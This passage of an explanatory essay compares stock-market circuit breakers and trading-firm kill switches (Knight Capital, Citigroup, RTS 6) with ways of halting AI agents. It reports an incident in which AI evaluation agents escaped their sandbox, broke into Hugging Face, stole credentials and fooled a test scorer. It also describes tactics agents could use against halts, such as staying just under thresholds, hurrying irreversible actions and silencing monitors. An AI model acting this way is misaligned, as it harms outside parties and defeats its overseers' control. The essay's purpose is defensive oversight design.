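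Suppose a share has averaged $100 and someone mistakenly offers a large block at $60. The price band immediately blocks any trade below $95. If ordinary buyers appear within 15 seconds, trading continues and the mistake has done little damage. If they don't, trading halts. Neither the band nor the halt prevents a faulty program from ruining the firm that runs it while prices stay inside the band.

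### 24 August 2015: halts that caused more halts

On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, US markets opened in turmoil and the new rule triggered 1,278 halts. Many involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning they often couldn't work out what the basket was worth. Nearly half of the shares the funds held had not started trading at the open on the New York Stock Exchange because of safeguards against a crash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Many traders stayed away, and the funds' prices plunged.

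Some halts then led to more halts. A fund might reopen at an unrealistically low price, with a new price band centred on it. As the price recovered, it hit the top of the band and trading stopped again. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports the SEC's preliminary finding that opening procedures and trading rules had made the day worse. Each safeguard was reasonable for a single share, but together they left traders without the prices they needed to value everything else.

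### How trading reopens

An exchange usually reopens trading in a share with an auction. During the halt, it collects buy and sell orders without carrying them out, then finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands. This works better than simply resuming trading because the first order to arrive does not set the price on its own.

After August 2015, the NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* acknowledged that markets needed better ways to cope when prices break down. Over the next two years, exchanges changed the rules for reopening trading in a single share. If the reopening auction would produce a price too far from the last reliable one, the exchange now extends the halt by five minutes and widens the acceptable range, so a halt no longer ends just because its time has run out. Other exchanges have to wait until the share's main exchange has reopened it.

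Reopening went more smoothly in March 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. CME has since begun reopening its futures five minutes before shares reopen, so that traders have a recent price to work from.

Exchanges also rehearse, which helps them find disagreements before a real crash. While preparing a test in 2019, they discovered that they had different plans for opening on the day after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure and tested it successfully in September 2020.

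### Market-wide halts in China, the United States and South Korea

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in early January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock markets. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The authorities withdrew the rule that evening.

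*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information and contributed to volatility. The rule probably wasn't solely to blame, because a temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, which gave other investors a separate reason to sell early.

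The US halts of March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, went better.

| Date | Trading stopped at | After trading resumed | Change by the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Prices rose, then fell again | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | A partial recovery, then a further fall | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | Lower at first, then a recovery that failed late in the day | −12% |
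| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | A further fall, then a rally | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which trading had halted. A pause can't cancel bad news about a pandemic, so the lower closes don't show that the halts failed. The exchanges' review judged the halts by whether trading became more orderly, and found that prices were much less volatile soon after trading resumed. Its conclusion that the halts calmed the market without causing harm is plausible, but exchanges and large trading firms were assessing their own rule.

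*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reaches a similar conclusion, but its details are less favorable to circuit breakers. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading reopened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares.

The US threshold has kept halts rare. On 4 April 2025, after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, the S&P 500 fell by about 6% and trading continued. In South Korea, halts became almost routine in 2026. The country's main index, the KOSPI, has circuit breakers at falls of 8%, 15% and 20%. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the index fell by more than 8% within minutes of opening on 6 November, and that the Korea Exchange activated a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year.

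South Korea also has a milder measure, the sidecar, which suspends only program trading (large automated orders) for five minutes. It triggers when KOSPI futures move by 5% and stay there for a minute. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that the sidecar had triggered 49 times on the KOSPI in 2026 by late September, compared with 26 times in the crisis year of 2008. It triggered on two consecutive trading days in November, according to *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026).

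The sidecar often failed to stop a fall. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) describes two days in July when prices kept falling after the sidecar until they triggered the full circuit breaker. On the second day the KOSPI fell as much as 12.63% but closed down 5.98%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 6 pct, trigger consecutive trading halts* (2026). The 20-minute halt may have contributed to the recovery, or investors may have decided that shares had become cheap.

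### The magnet effect

When investors can see that a trading halt is near, their rush to sell before it may trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose the index has fallen by 6% and trading will stop at 7%. An investor who planned to sell later in the day now has a reason to sell immediately, because she may soon be unable to. Other investors reason the same way, and some sell only because they expect the rest to. Their orders push the index closer to 7%, which gives those who haven't sold yet a stronger reason to hurry.

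Nervous trading near the threshold has a similar result even if it isn't all in one direction. If a price moves randomly with no overall trend, the probability that it falls by a further distance *b* before the close is

*P* = 2Φ(−*b*/*s*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the price's movement over the rest of the day, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the threshold is 1% away and *s* is 1%, the probability of a halt is about 32%. If the approaching threshold makes traders nervous and raises *s* to 1.5%, the probability rises to 50%.

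Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model that explains why sensible investors might behave this way. Two groups disagree about how well shares will do. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares, which is tolerable while they can sell at any moment. Once the market closes, they cannot sell, and a further fall could take everything they have. They therefore have to sell shares and pay off their debts before the halt. The only buyers are the pessimists, who will take the extra shares only at a lower price. Everyone can work this out in advance, so the price starts to fall before the halt.

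In this model, volatility rises steeply near the threshold, trading surges, and large falls become more likely than large rises. Chen and colleagues also found evidence of these patterns in market data. In an earlier draft with the same title, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded that a circuit breaker lowers share prices and raises the chance of reaching its own threshold. In the published version, circuit breakers make investors worse off by preventing trades that spread risk, but can make them better off by preventing trades based on mistaken beliefs.

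Other evidence is less favourable to the theory. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, studied March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rush to sell. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) finds no consensus among researchers. One study it cites found a magnet effect in South Korean shares, while another found that prices of US Treasury bond futures tended to reverse as they approached a limit.

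The effect is hard to measure because bad news both pushes prices towards the threshold and makes trading more volatile, so high volatility near a threshold could come from the news alone. The halts of March 2020 are also hard to use as a test because three of them began within six minutes of the opening, including one on 16 March that left traders one second to rush to trade before it.

If the model is right, the effect should be strongest when investors fear being locked in for a long time. China's rule was close to a worst case, because after the first halt a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day. A US investor facing a 15-minute halt at 7%, with the next threshold six points lower, has much less to fear. China's failure is therefore a good reason to avoid its thresholds, but a weak argument against circuit breakers in general.

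Triggering halts by volatility instead of price level might also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that this reduces the magnet effect in a mathematical model. Hong Kong does not fully halt trading in major shares. When a price moves too far in five minutes, Lee explains, trading continues within a price band for the next five. In a computer simulation of mistaken sell orders, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that a price limit and a halt prevented falls about equally well when they had the same settings.

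### What AI operators could copy

Automatic execution is the easiest feature of circuit breakers to transfer, provided software can count the trigger. Anthropic's coding agent already has a rule like this, which stops it after three blocked actions in a row. In OpenAI's hacking test, a suitable trigger would have been any connection from the shared package service to an address not on a list of approved package sources. A rule that paused the test when agents reached the internet on 8 July 2026 would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI would have needed to log such connections and write the rule before the test, when nobody knew how the agents would get out.

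Publishing the trigger inside the company would also help the people on duty. In June, OpenAI's responders had to judge whether agents probing a network were a problem or part of the test. A rule agreed beforehand would have settled whether to halt them, and nobody could have blamed the responder for the lost results. Customers can also prepare for a halt whose trigger is published, as brokers do.

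Graded levels let an operator respond early without stopping everything. One forbidden connection might pause one agent, while five in an hour might pause the whole test. China's experience suggests setting the levels far enough apart that people have time to use the first pause before the second begins.

A short halt costs less, so it needs less evidence. At the invented company in the earlier calculations, the threshold for a full halt was 0.5%. If a 15-minute pause cost a twentieth as much and gave staff enough time to prevent the same damage, the threshold would be 0.025%. This lower threshold is justified only if someone uses the 15 minutes, because waiting alone won't fix a rogue agent, though it may calm a panicking market. The exchanges' newer rule for single shares is therefore a better model than a simple timer. Under that rule, a halt continues until the auction meets a condition.

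### Where the comparison with markets fails

The S&P 500 is a single public number that nobody seriously disputes, and regulators have decades of daily prices from which to estimate how often it falls by 7%. No equivalent number exists for whether an AI system has gone rogue. One monitor may flag an agent's reasoning while another detects nothing wrong in its network traffic. An operator can also make alarms rarer by adjusting its own monitor, and every software update may change what a suspicion score of 70 means.

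The right threshold can change after a number is agreed. Thresholds set in Dow points became too sensitive as the Dow rose. An AI operator that allows 1,000 outside connections a day could have the same problem if it later runs ten times as many agents. A limit per agent would adjust automatically, but it could hide a dangerous increase in total connections.

Exchanges can also cancel some of the trades made before a halt takes effect. They did so after the flash crash, and options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts of March 2020 had begun. An operator can't undo the theft of a password once an AI agent has sent it to someone else's computer.

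The most serious difference is that a capable AI system, unlike a price, might try to avoid the threshold, just as OpenAI's agents looked for ways to fool their test's scorer. An agent that knows it will be stopped after 100 suspicious actions could stop at 99. It might also hurry to finish something irreversible before the halt, as investors hurry to trade in the magnet effect.

Hiding the exact thresholds from the agents would make both tactics harder, though an agent could still discover them by testing the limits or reading what other agents have left behind. Auditors and regulators could still see the thresholds. An operator also needs people who can order a halt when no rule has triggered.

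A better protection is to limit the harmful activity itself, so that an agent that stays below the limit also does less damage. Suppose an agent may copy no more than 100 files an hour. An agent that knows the rule could copy 99 an hour, or 2,376 a day. A second limit of 500 files a day would stop it after about five hours. But these limits apply to each agent separately, and about 1,200 agents used the message board in July. At 99 files each, they could together copy 118,800 files in the first hour without triggering either rule. Operators therefore also need a limit on the total, just as exchanges have rules for halting the whole market as well as single shares.

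## Kill switches at trading firms: Knight Capital and after

Market-wide circuit breakers respond to falling prices, so they offer little protection when a trading firm's own software sends orders by mistake. The firm itself has to stop the software. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, took about 45 minutes to do so and lost more than $460 million. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

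### One server out of eight

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012 it was updating SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes what went wrong.

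The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop. Knight did not retest the function after the move.

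Knight meant to replace Power Peg with the new code, but a technician did not copy that code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began e-mailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them, so the firm missed a chance to fix the fault before it did any damage.

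After the market opened, the faulty code processed only 212 customer orders, but turned them into millions of smaller ones and made 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

### Why nobody disconnected the router

Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, so most of the delay came after detection. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The firm relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. The SEC's findings mention nobody responsible for deciding to stop it. An engineer who disconnected SMARS would have had to cut off customers on their own judgement.

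Knight's tools made the decision harder. The unwanted shares collected in an account that held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares came from. The monitoring screen raised no alerts, did not display the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. One trading group at the firm did have software that shut down some of its strategies when they exceeded set limits.

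One attempted repair made matters worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, presumably because they suspected the recent change. Power Peg was still on those servers, and the flag now started it there too. If Knight spread orders evenly across the servers, the share reaching faulty code rose from one in eight to all of them. The repair could help only if the team had correctly identified the cause, whereas disconnecting SMARS would have worked whatever the cause was.

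### What each minute cost

Knight's average loss was

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

or about $170,000 a second. The later minutes probably cost more than the earlier ones because of the failed repair.

The cost-loss rule from the earlier calculations clearly favors disconnecting SMARS. Suppose disconnecting it would have cost $5 million in lost business, an invented figure. Ten more minutes of faulty trading cost about $102 million on average, so disconnecting was worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault was above about 5%. The chance was surely much higher, because a huge position was growing and nobody could explain it.

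An automatic limit could have acted sooner than any person. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, or about $148 million per minute of trading. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Even a limit 100 times higher would have triggered after about 80 seconds, when Knight would have lost about $14 million at the average rate of loss. Almost any plausible limit would have prevented most of the loss if software had enforced it.

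### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business tried to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup lost $48 million. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined it about £62 million in total.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index, each worth about $7,700, instead of the box for dollars. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the order's value. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

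At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were for soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of those at once.

| Control | Effect on the $444 billion order |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual shares | Stopped $248 billion |
| Warnings that the trader could override | Stopped nothing |
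| Final confirmation, showing about $196 billion | Stopped nothing; the trader clicked "OK" |
| Rejections for missing data or closed markets | Stopped $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once trading had begun | Suspended $163 billion |
| Trader's cancellation at 09:10:30 | Ended the remaining orders, after sales of $1.4 billion |

Software stopped about 94% of the order by value, although the $7 billion was partly luck, because some markets were closed for a holiday. The selling program also spread its sales over the day. If it had sent everything at once, cancelling 14 minutes later would have been almost useless.

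The monitoring software raised 284 alerts about unusually large orders in the first six seconds. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not pass the alerts on. It was telephoning other desks and reading the news to find out why European markets were falling. The trader noticed a strange figure on a risk display at 09:07 and needed several attempts to cancel the order. A separate risk team, whose system had filtered out most of the alerts, e-mailed a warning 20 minutes after the cancellation.

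Traders had probably come to take the warning window less seriously before that morning. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who had closed a similar warning in November 2020 explained that traders often saw it because of problems with data and price limits. Citigroup's internal reviewers found the same year that managers were not monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks.

Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit of $4 billion on the total value of such an order. The London desk had none until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error. The same limit in London would have been about 70 times the trade the trader intended and less than 1% of the one entered, so it would have stopped the whole order with little risk of blocking normal business.

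### What the rules require

In 2012, Knight was already subject to a US rule on automatic checks, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), usually called Rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule. It covers brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give customers access to them. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

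The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which Britain also applies. It adds an explicit requirement for a kill switch, which it calls "kill functionality".

| | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order leaves | Reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have unreasonable prices or sizes, or appear to be duplicates | Block orders with unreasonable prices, values or volumes, and limit the number of messages |
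| Orders already sent | No kill switch specified | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange |
| Who can act | The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial checks; no particular person has to order a stop | The firm writes a policy for using the kill function; compliance staff must have access to it or be able to reach someone who does at all times |
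| Alerts | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades | Within five seconds, to help staff identify unexpected trading |
| Testing | Review effectiveness at least once a year; the chief executive certifies compliance | Test shutdown and continuity plans every year; stress-test controls at twice the busiest level of the past six months |

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance on RTS 6 from the EU's financial markets regulator, allows a firm to use several switches and procedures instead of a single switch, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any chosen group of them. The firm must therefore know which program and which trader, desk or client is behind each order.

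Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have saved Knight, because it would not have reversed the completed trades or stopped SMARS from sending new orders. RTS 6 also requires a safeguard much closer to what Knight needed, a limit on how many times a trading strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system shuts off automatically until a designated employee turns it back on.

RTS 6 lets firms override their own checks and submit a blocked order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management team must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it. At Citigroup, by contrast, the trader who had made the mistake could dismiss the soft warnings with a click.

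The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own kill function as a backup. They can use it when a firm is technically unable to delete its orders or when an order book contains erroneous duplicates.

### Whether the controls work

Supervisors have better evidence that trading firms have controls than that those controls work in an emergency. ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls, which automatically check each order before it is sent. *Mind the Gaps*, an analysis by the consulting firm Deloitte, describes the exercise as a follow-up to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, where Citigroup had sent some of its mistaken orders. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had the checks, but that their practices often differed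 and were not always robust.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not clearly defined who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. Some firms tested their programs against too few market conditions. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

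The FCA reviewed only ten firms and relied largely on their self-assessments, supplemented by data requests and meetings. Its published findings do not cover how quickly anyone could use a kill switch. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives national regulators further guidance on areas including pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing.

Paper reviews can miss serious weaknesses. Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate less than five months before the failure, after reviews that had not considered whether SMARS might malfunction. According to the PRA, a November 2020 audit of Citigroup's electronic trading desk rated its automatic checks and alert monitoring as effective. In May 2022, while covering for absent colleagues, the same desk failed to pass on 284 alerts.

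### Stopping before diagnosing

Knight's experience strongly supports stopping a system before looking for the cause, when stopping would do little harm compared with the damage from letting it run. An AI operator can end a suspicious run, save its records and investigate from a copy. In an emergency, the people on duty should be free to reduce what an agent can do, but they should need someone else's approval for any change meant to let it keep running.

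Restoring an earlier version of the software is not a safe substitute for stopping the system. Knight's team did this and spread the fault to seven more servers. An AI operator that restored last month's software while agents were running might bring back permissions it had since removed or a security flaw it had since fixed.

The case for stopping first is weaker when an abrupt stop does serious harm. A trading firm that disconnects still owns its shares, whose value can fall, so RTS 6 requires a plan for managing open positions and a way to shut down without disrupting the market. Similarly, stopping an AI agent might leave a hospital's patient records only partly moved to a new database. Before deploying the agent, the operator needs a plan for finishing or reversing that work, because people improvise badly under this pressure, as Knight's staff did for 45 minutes.

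### Hard limits instead of warnings

A warning is useful when a person has time to read it and good reason to take it seriously. Citigroup's trader had 711 warnings in one window. A hard limit is safer where legitimate work never comes near a dangerous level. For example, if an operator's coding agents normally read no more than five passwords in a task, software could block any agent that tries to read 50 and require a second person to approve an exception for that task only.

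Hard limits can become too loose if nobody maintains them. During the market turmoil of March 2020, Citigroup raised its threshold for suspending trading in a share from a 5% price movement to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change until after the error two years later, when the bank restored the 5% threshold. The FCA found that the lower threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. An AI operator that relaxes a limit for an unusual project should give the change an expiry date.

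Operators also have to control who can change a limit, because a limit is not much stronger than a warning if the people it constrains can raise it themselves. The PRA found that, over about a year, Citigroup traders in another part of the business changed one limit roughly 985 times without the approval the bank's policy required. The traders didn't know they needed it.

### Testing the switch

A separate Citigroup incident in May 2021 shows how a control can fail unnoticed. The bank had switched off one check because another system already performed it, and a software bug disabled several others, including the one for duplicate orders. The program began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. An exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's technicians asked the trading desk for approval and had manually cancelled the main order by 14:45. By then the program had generated 1,066,493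 orders. At 600 a second that takes about half an hour, so the fault had probably begun some 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

The bank's monitoring raised no alarm because the disabled check could not trigger one. Staff saw no alerts, just as they would have on a day without problems. An AI operator can guard against this by regularly having a test agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action. The operator's staff then confirm that the software blocks it and that the alert reaches someone who can order a halt.

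Testing each part separately is not enough. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its programs system by system without following an order through all of them. For AI, a full test would run from the first suspicious action until the last agent stops, and would record how long each step took. It should sometimes take place at a weekend with the staff who cover for absent colleagues, because Citigroup's error came on a public holiday and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend.

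Tests can also cause accidents. After a weekend recovery exercise in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask more broadly whether its systems could send mistaken orders, as SMARS did ten months later.

### Where an AI system has no order book

A trading firm's kill switch depends on the order book, the exchange's list of orders waiting to trade, where the firm can find and cancel its own orders. An AI agent may send e-mails, change files on several services and start programs on rented computers. No central list covers all these actions, and the operator can't withdraw an e-mail after someone has read it.

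An operator can build a partial equivalent by routing its agents' outside actions through a single gateway that records which agent requested each action and briefly holds the risky ones. If the gateway holds payments and outgoing e-mails for ten minutes, an operator that orders a halt eight minutes after an agent goes wrong can cancel all of that agent's harmful payments and e-mails. An operator that takes 25 minutes can still cancel those from the last ten. But some work can't wait ten minutes, and the gateway needs strong protection. OpenAI's agents escaped by taking control of a service that all their sandboxes shared.

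AI operators also have no equivalent of an exchange that can cancel everything for them. A cloud provider can shut off the computers it owns, and a website can block an agent's account, but each can stop only activity on its own systems, as Hugging Face found in July.

Trading losses fall mainly on the firm that causes them, although Knight's orders did distort the prices that other investors paid. Knight could also see its position growing. When an AI agent damages someone else's systems, its operator may not pay for the harm or even be able to see it.

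## Who has the authority to halt

Knight Capital's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect faulty software, which traded for 45 minutes. An AI operator can avoid a similar delay by deciding in advance who or what may order a halt. It can give the power to the responder on duty, to senior managers, or to software that acts automatically. A government can also give itself this power by law.

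| Who can halt | Likely speed | Knowledge | Incentives | Scope for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder on duty | Minutes | Sees the alarm and the logs, but may not know what other teams have found | Fears blame for a needless halt | Small if the power covers only a few systems |
| Senior manager or committee | Minutes to hours, longer at night | Can combine several teams' findings, but depends on briefings | Wants to meet release dates and avoid a disaster | Can overrule or bury a warning |
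| Automatic system | Seconds | Detects only what its designers chose to measure | Has no fear of blame, but its designers may | Outsiders or agents may trigger or evade it |
| Government | Hours to days | Relies mostly on what companies report | Cares about harm to the public, but also about politics | Can punish a disfavoured company or country |

An operator can let several people and programs order a halt independently. This makes a missed alarm less likely but a needless halt more likely. The tradeoff is worthwhile when halting does little harm, as when it ends only one agent's run. Halting a service that hospitals rely on should require more checks.

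### The responder on duty

A responder who can order a halt alone doesn't have to find a manager and explain the problem. In the invented case of the agent copying passwords, halving the detection delay left eight minutes to spare. Waiting ten minutes for a manager's approval would have made the halt two minutes too late.

The main objection to giving responders more authority is that they often know too little. More authority would not have changed the advice OpenAI's on-call staff gave on 27 June 2026, but knowing what another team had seen in May might have.

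Responders may also be afraid to use their authority to halt. A junior employee who stops an important training run at 3 a.m. may reasonably worry about the reaction in the morning. Staff are unlikely to use their written authority if the operator punished the last person who did. The operator can promise not to penalise halts made in good faith, and can review dismissed alarms as carefully as needless halts.

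A malicious or bribed responder could stop systems to harm the company. The operator can limit the damage by letting one person stop a test or a group of AI agents but requiring two people to stop a public service. The second person should be easy to reach, or the safeguard will do more harm by delaying the response to real emergencies than good by preventing sabotage.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

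In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described new rules for its research systems. When monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions find something concerning, OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment immediately. If the safety, security and research teams can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

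The new rule reverses the burden of proof. In June, the test continued because nobody made a convincing case for stopping it. Now anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false, and unresolved doubt leads to a pause.

The change greatly lowers the threshold for halting. A team that stops a test only when it thinks danger is more likely than not has a threshold of 50%. If "conclusively" means 99% sure that the alarm is false, the new threshold is 1%. Under the cost-loss rule, a 1% threshold makes sense when a halt would prevent at least 100 times as much damage as it causes. If pausing an evaluation costs $50,000, that threshold is worthwhile when a real emergency would do more than $5 million of damage, which is easy to imagine if agents break into another company. If halting a public service costs $2 million, the damage would have to exceed $200 million.

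The number of needless pauses under the rule depends on how quickly staff can clear false alarms. If a laboratory receives 20 severe alerts a week, 19 of them false, and staff can clear 80% of the false ones in time, it will pause needlessly about four times a week. The rule also gives researchers a good reason to document what their tests allow, because alerts from well-documented tests are easier to clear.

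One weakness is that the research team whose work is at stake helps to judge the alarm. On a strict reading, any of the three teams can force a pause, because a finding that one of them disputes is hardly conclusive. In practice, a tired security engineer may defer to the researchers who designed the test. OpenAI also needs a clear definition of a false alarm, or responders may clear an alarm merely because they can explain it, as they could on 27 June. An alarm should count as false only if the agent did not do what the monitor reported, or if it had permission to do it.

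### How long the rule can take

The 30-minute target for notification starts when a monitor finds the activity, so the longest delay that the rule allows is

detection + 30 minutes + 30 minutes + execution

If the monitor takes 10 minutes to notice the problem and staff take 20 minutes to stop every copy of the agent, the total is 90 minutes. It could be longer, because the notification time is only a goal.

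The July timeline can be used to check whether an hour is fast enough. On 19 July, an alert arrived at 12:03. Under the new rule, staff would have had to order a pause by 13:03. That would have left OpenAI 100 minutes to carry out the order before agents read 956 stored passwords and keys at 14:43. OpenAI actually began stopping the runs at 17:37.

The attack on Hugging Face moved faster. At 03:12 on 11 July, an agent built a data file designed to make a Hugging Face server reveal secrets. An agent uploaded the file at 04:35, and the server returned internal data three minutes later. By 05:04, working credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on the agents' message board. The rule allows an hour for notification and checking, so if a monitor had flagged the agent at 03:12, the order to halt would have come by 04:12, before the leak. If the monitor had flagged only the upload, the order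 might have come as late as 05:35, half an hour after the credentials had spread. Allowing an hour is therefore reasonable only if the monitor detects preparations for an attack.

Authority to halt a test doesn't help if nobody answers the page. OpenAI is building software to end an evaluation automatically when paged staff do not respond "within a short period of time", but it has not published the limit. If the limit were 10 minutes, an unanswered alarm would stop the test sooner than one that a person was still investigating. That is sensible, because an investigation may produce a reason to continue.

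The software should require the responder to make a decision, because someone who only had to acknowledge the page could fall asleep again and leave the agents running. The planned automatic stop applies to evaluations, which are usually easy to repeat. Abruptly stopping a public product could do much more harm.

### Decision rights and other developers

OpenAI is also writing a protocol that will specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, contact affected outsiders and approve a restart. It will list the behaviours that staff must report to more senior people, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The list addresses a failure that the 30-minute rule does not. It would have required the on-call staff who found the message board in June to tell the company's leaders, even though they thought the test could continue.

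OpenAI's rule is more precise than the policies RAND surveyed in July 2025. For example, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) allowed the company to shut down a system completely if letting it run would materially raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. This condition was sensible but left the timing to the company's judgement. Anthropic has authorised software to stop a coding agent after repeated blocked actions, which is precise but covers only one agent's session.

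### Senior managers and committees

Senior managers can see connections that a responder misses, such as those between the warnings different groups at OpenAI had received by 7 July 2026. They can also take responsibility for a costly halt, arrange help for customers and call other companies.

Executives usually learn about an emergency from someone else, and they are under commercial pressure, which reportedly shaped how OpenAI's executives answered the early warning about monitoring. A manager responsible for a release date has a reason to hope that an alarm is false. The same manager may also have to explain a disaster, which is a reason to halt, but a disaster usually seems unlikely, while halting is certain to delay the release.

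Committees add the problem of reaching people. Suppose five executives may authorise a halt, and each has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes at a weekend. If all five must agree, the chance of reaching them in time is only

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If any two can order the halt, the chance is

1 − 0.2⁵ − 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 99%

The calculation assumes that their absences are unrelated, which would be wrong if all five were on the same flight. Even so, an operator that wants more than one senior opinion should let any two members order a halt. Requiring unanimity makes more sense for keeping a suspicious system running.

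OpenAI's existing safety committees handle slower work. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, assesses models and safeguards and advises the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices. These groups can set the rules for a halt and review how staff used them, but a responder should not have to wait for either to meet.

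### Automatic systems

An automatic halt still depends on human judgement, but people exercise it in advance. Engineers and managers can argue for weeks about a trigger, test it on old records and ask outsiders for advice. In an emergency, the software then acts in seconds, and nobody has to find the courage to order the halt.

However, the software can only apply the judgement its designers put into it. A limit on outside connections would miss an agent that did its damage inside the company. If an AI monitor's opinion triggers the halt, the operator has given one AI system authority over others, and the monitor and the agent may both misunderstand the same situation.

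The halting system can also become a target. An agent that obtained credentials for a monitoring tool, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July, might be able to silence an alarm or halt the defenders' own systems. An operator should therefore keep the halting system's credentials out of reach of the agents it monitors, and let that system stop activity but not grant access or start anything new.

### Why involve a government?

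Only a government can force an unwilling operator to halt. This power matters most when the AI would harm people outside the operator's organization. A government can also coordinate a halt across several companies, which no single operator has the authority to do.

A government's great disadvantage is that it learns about an emergency late. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so it could not have told an official. A government could also abuse the power to halt more than a responder could. An official who can shut down any large AI service could threaten a company over its politics or cut off a foreign country during a trade dispute.

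### The AI Kill Switch Act

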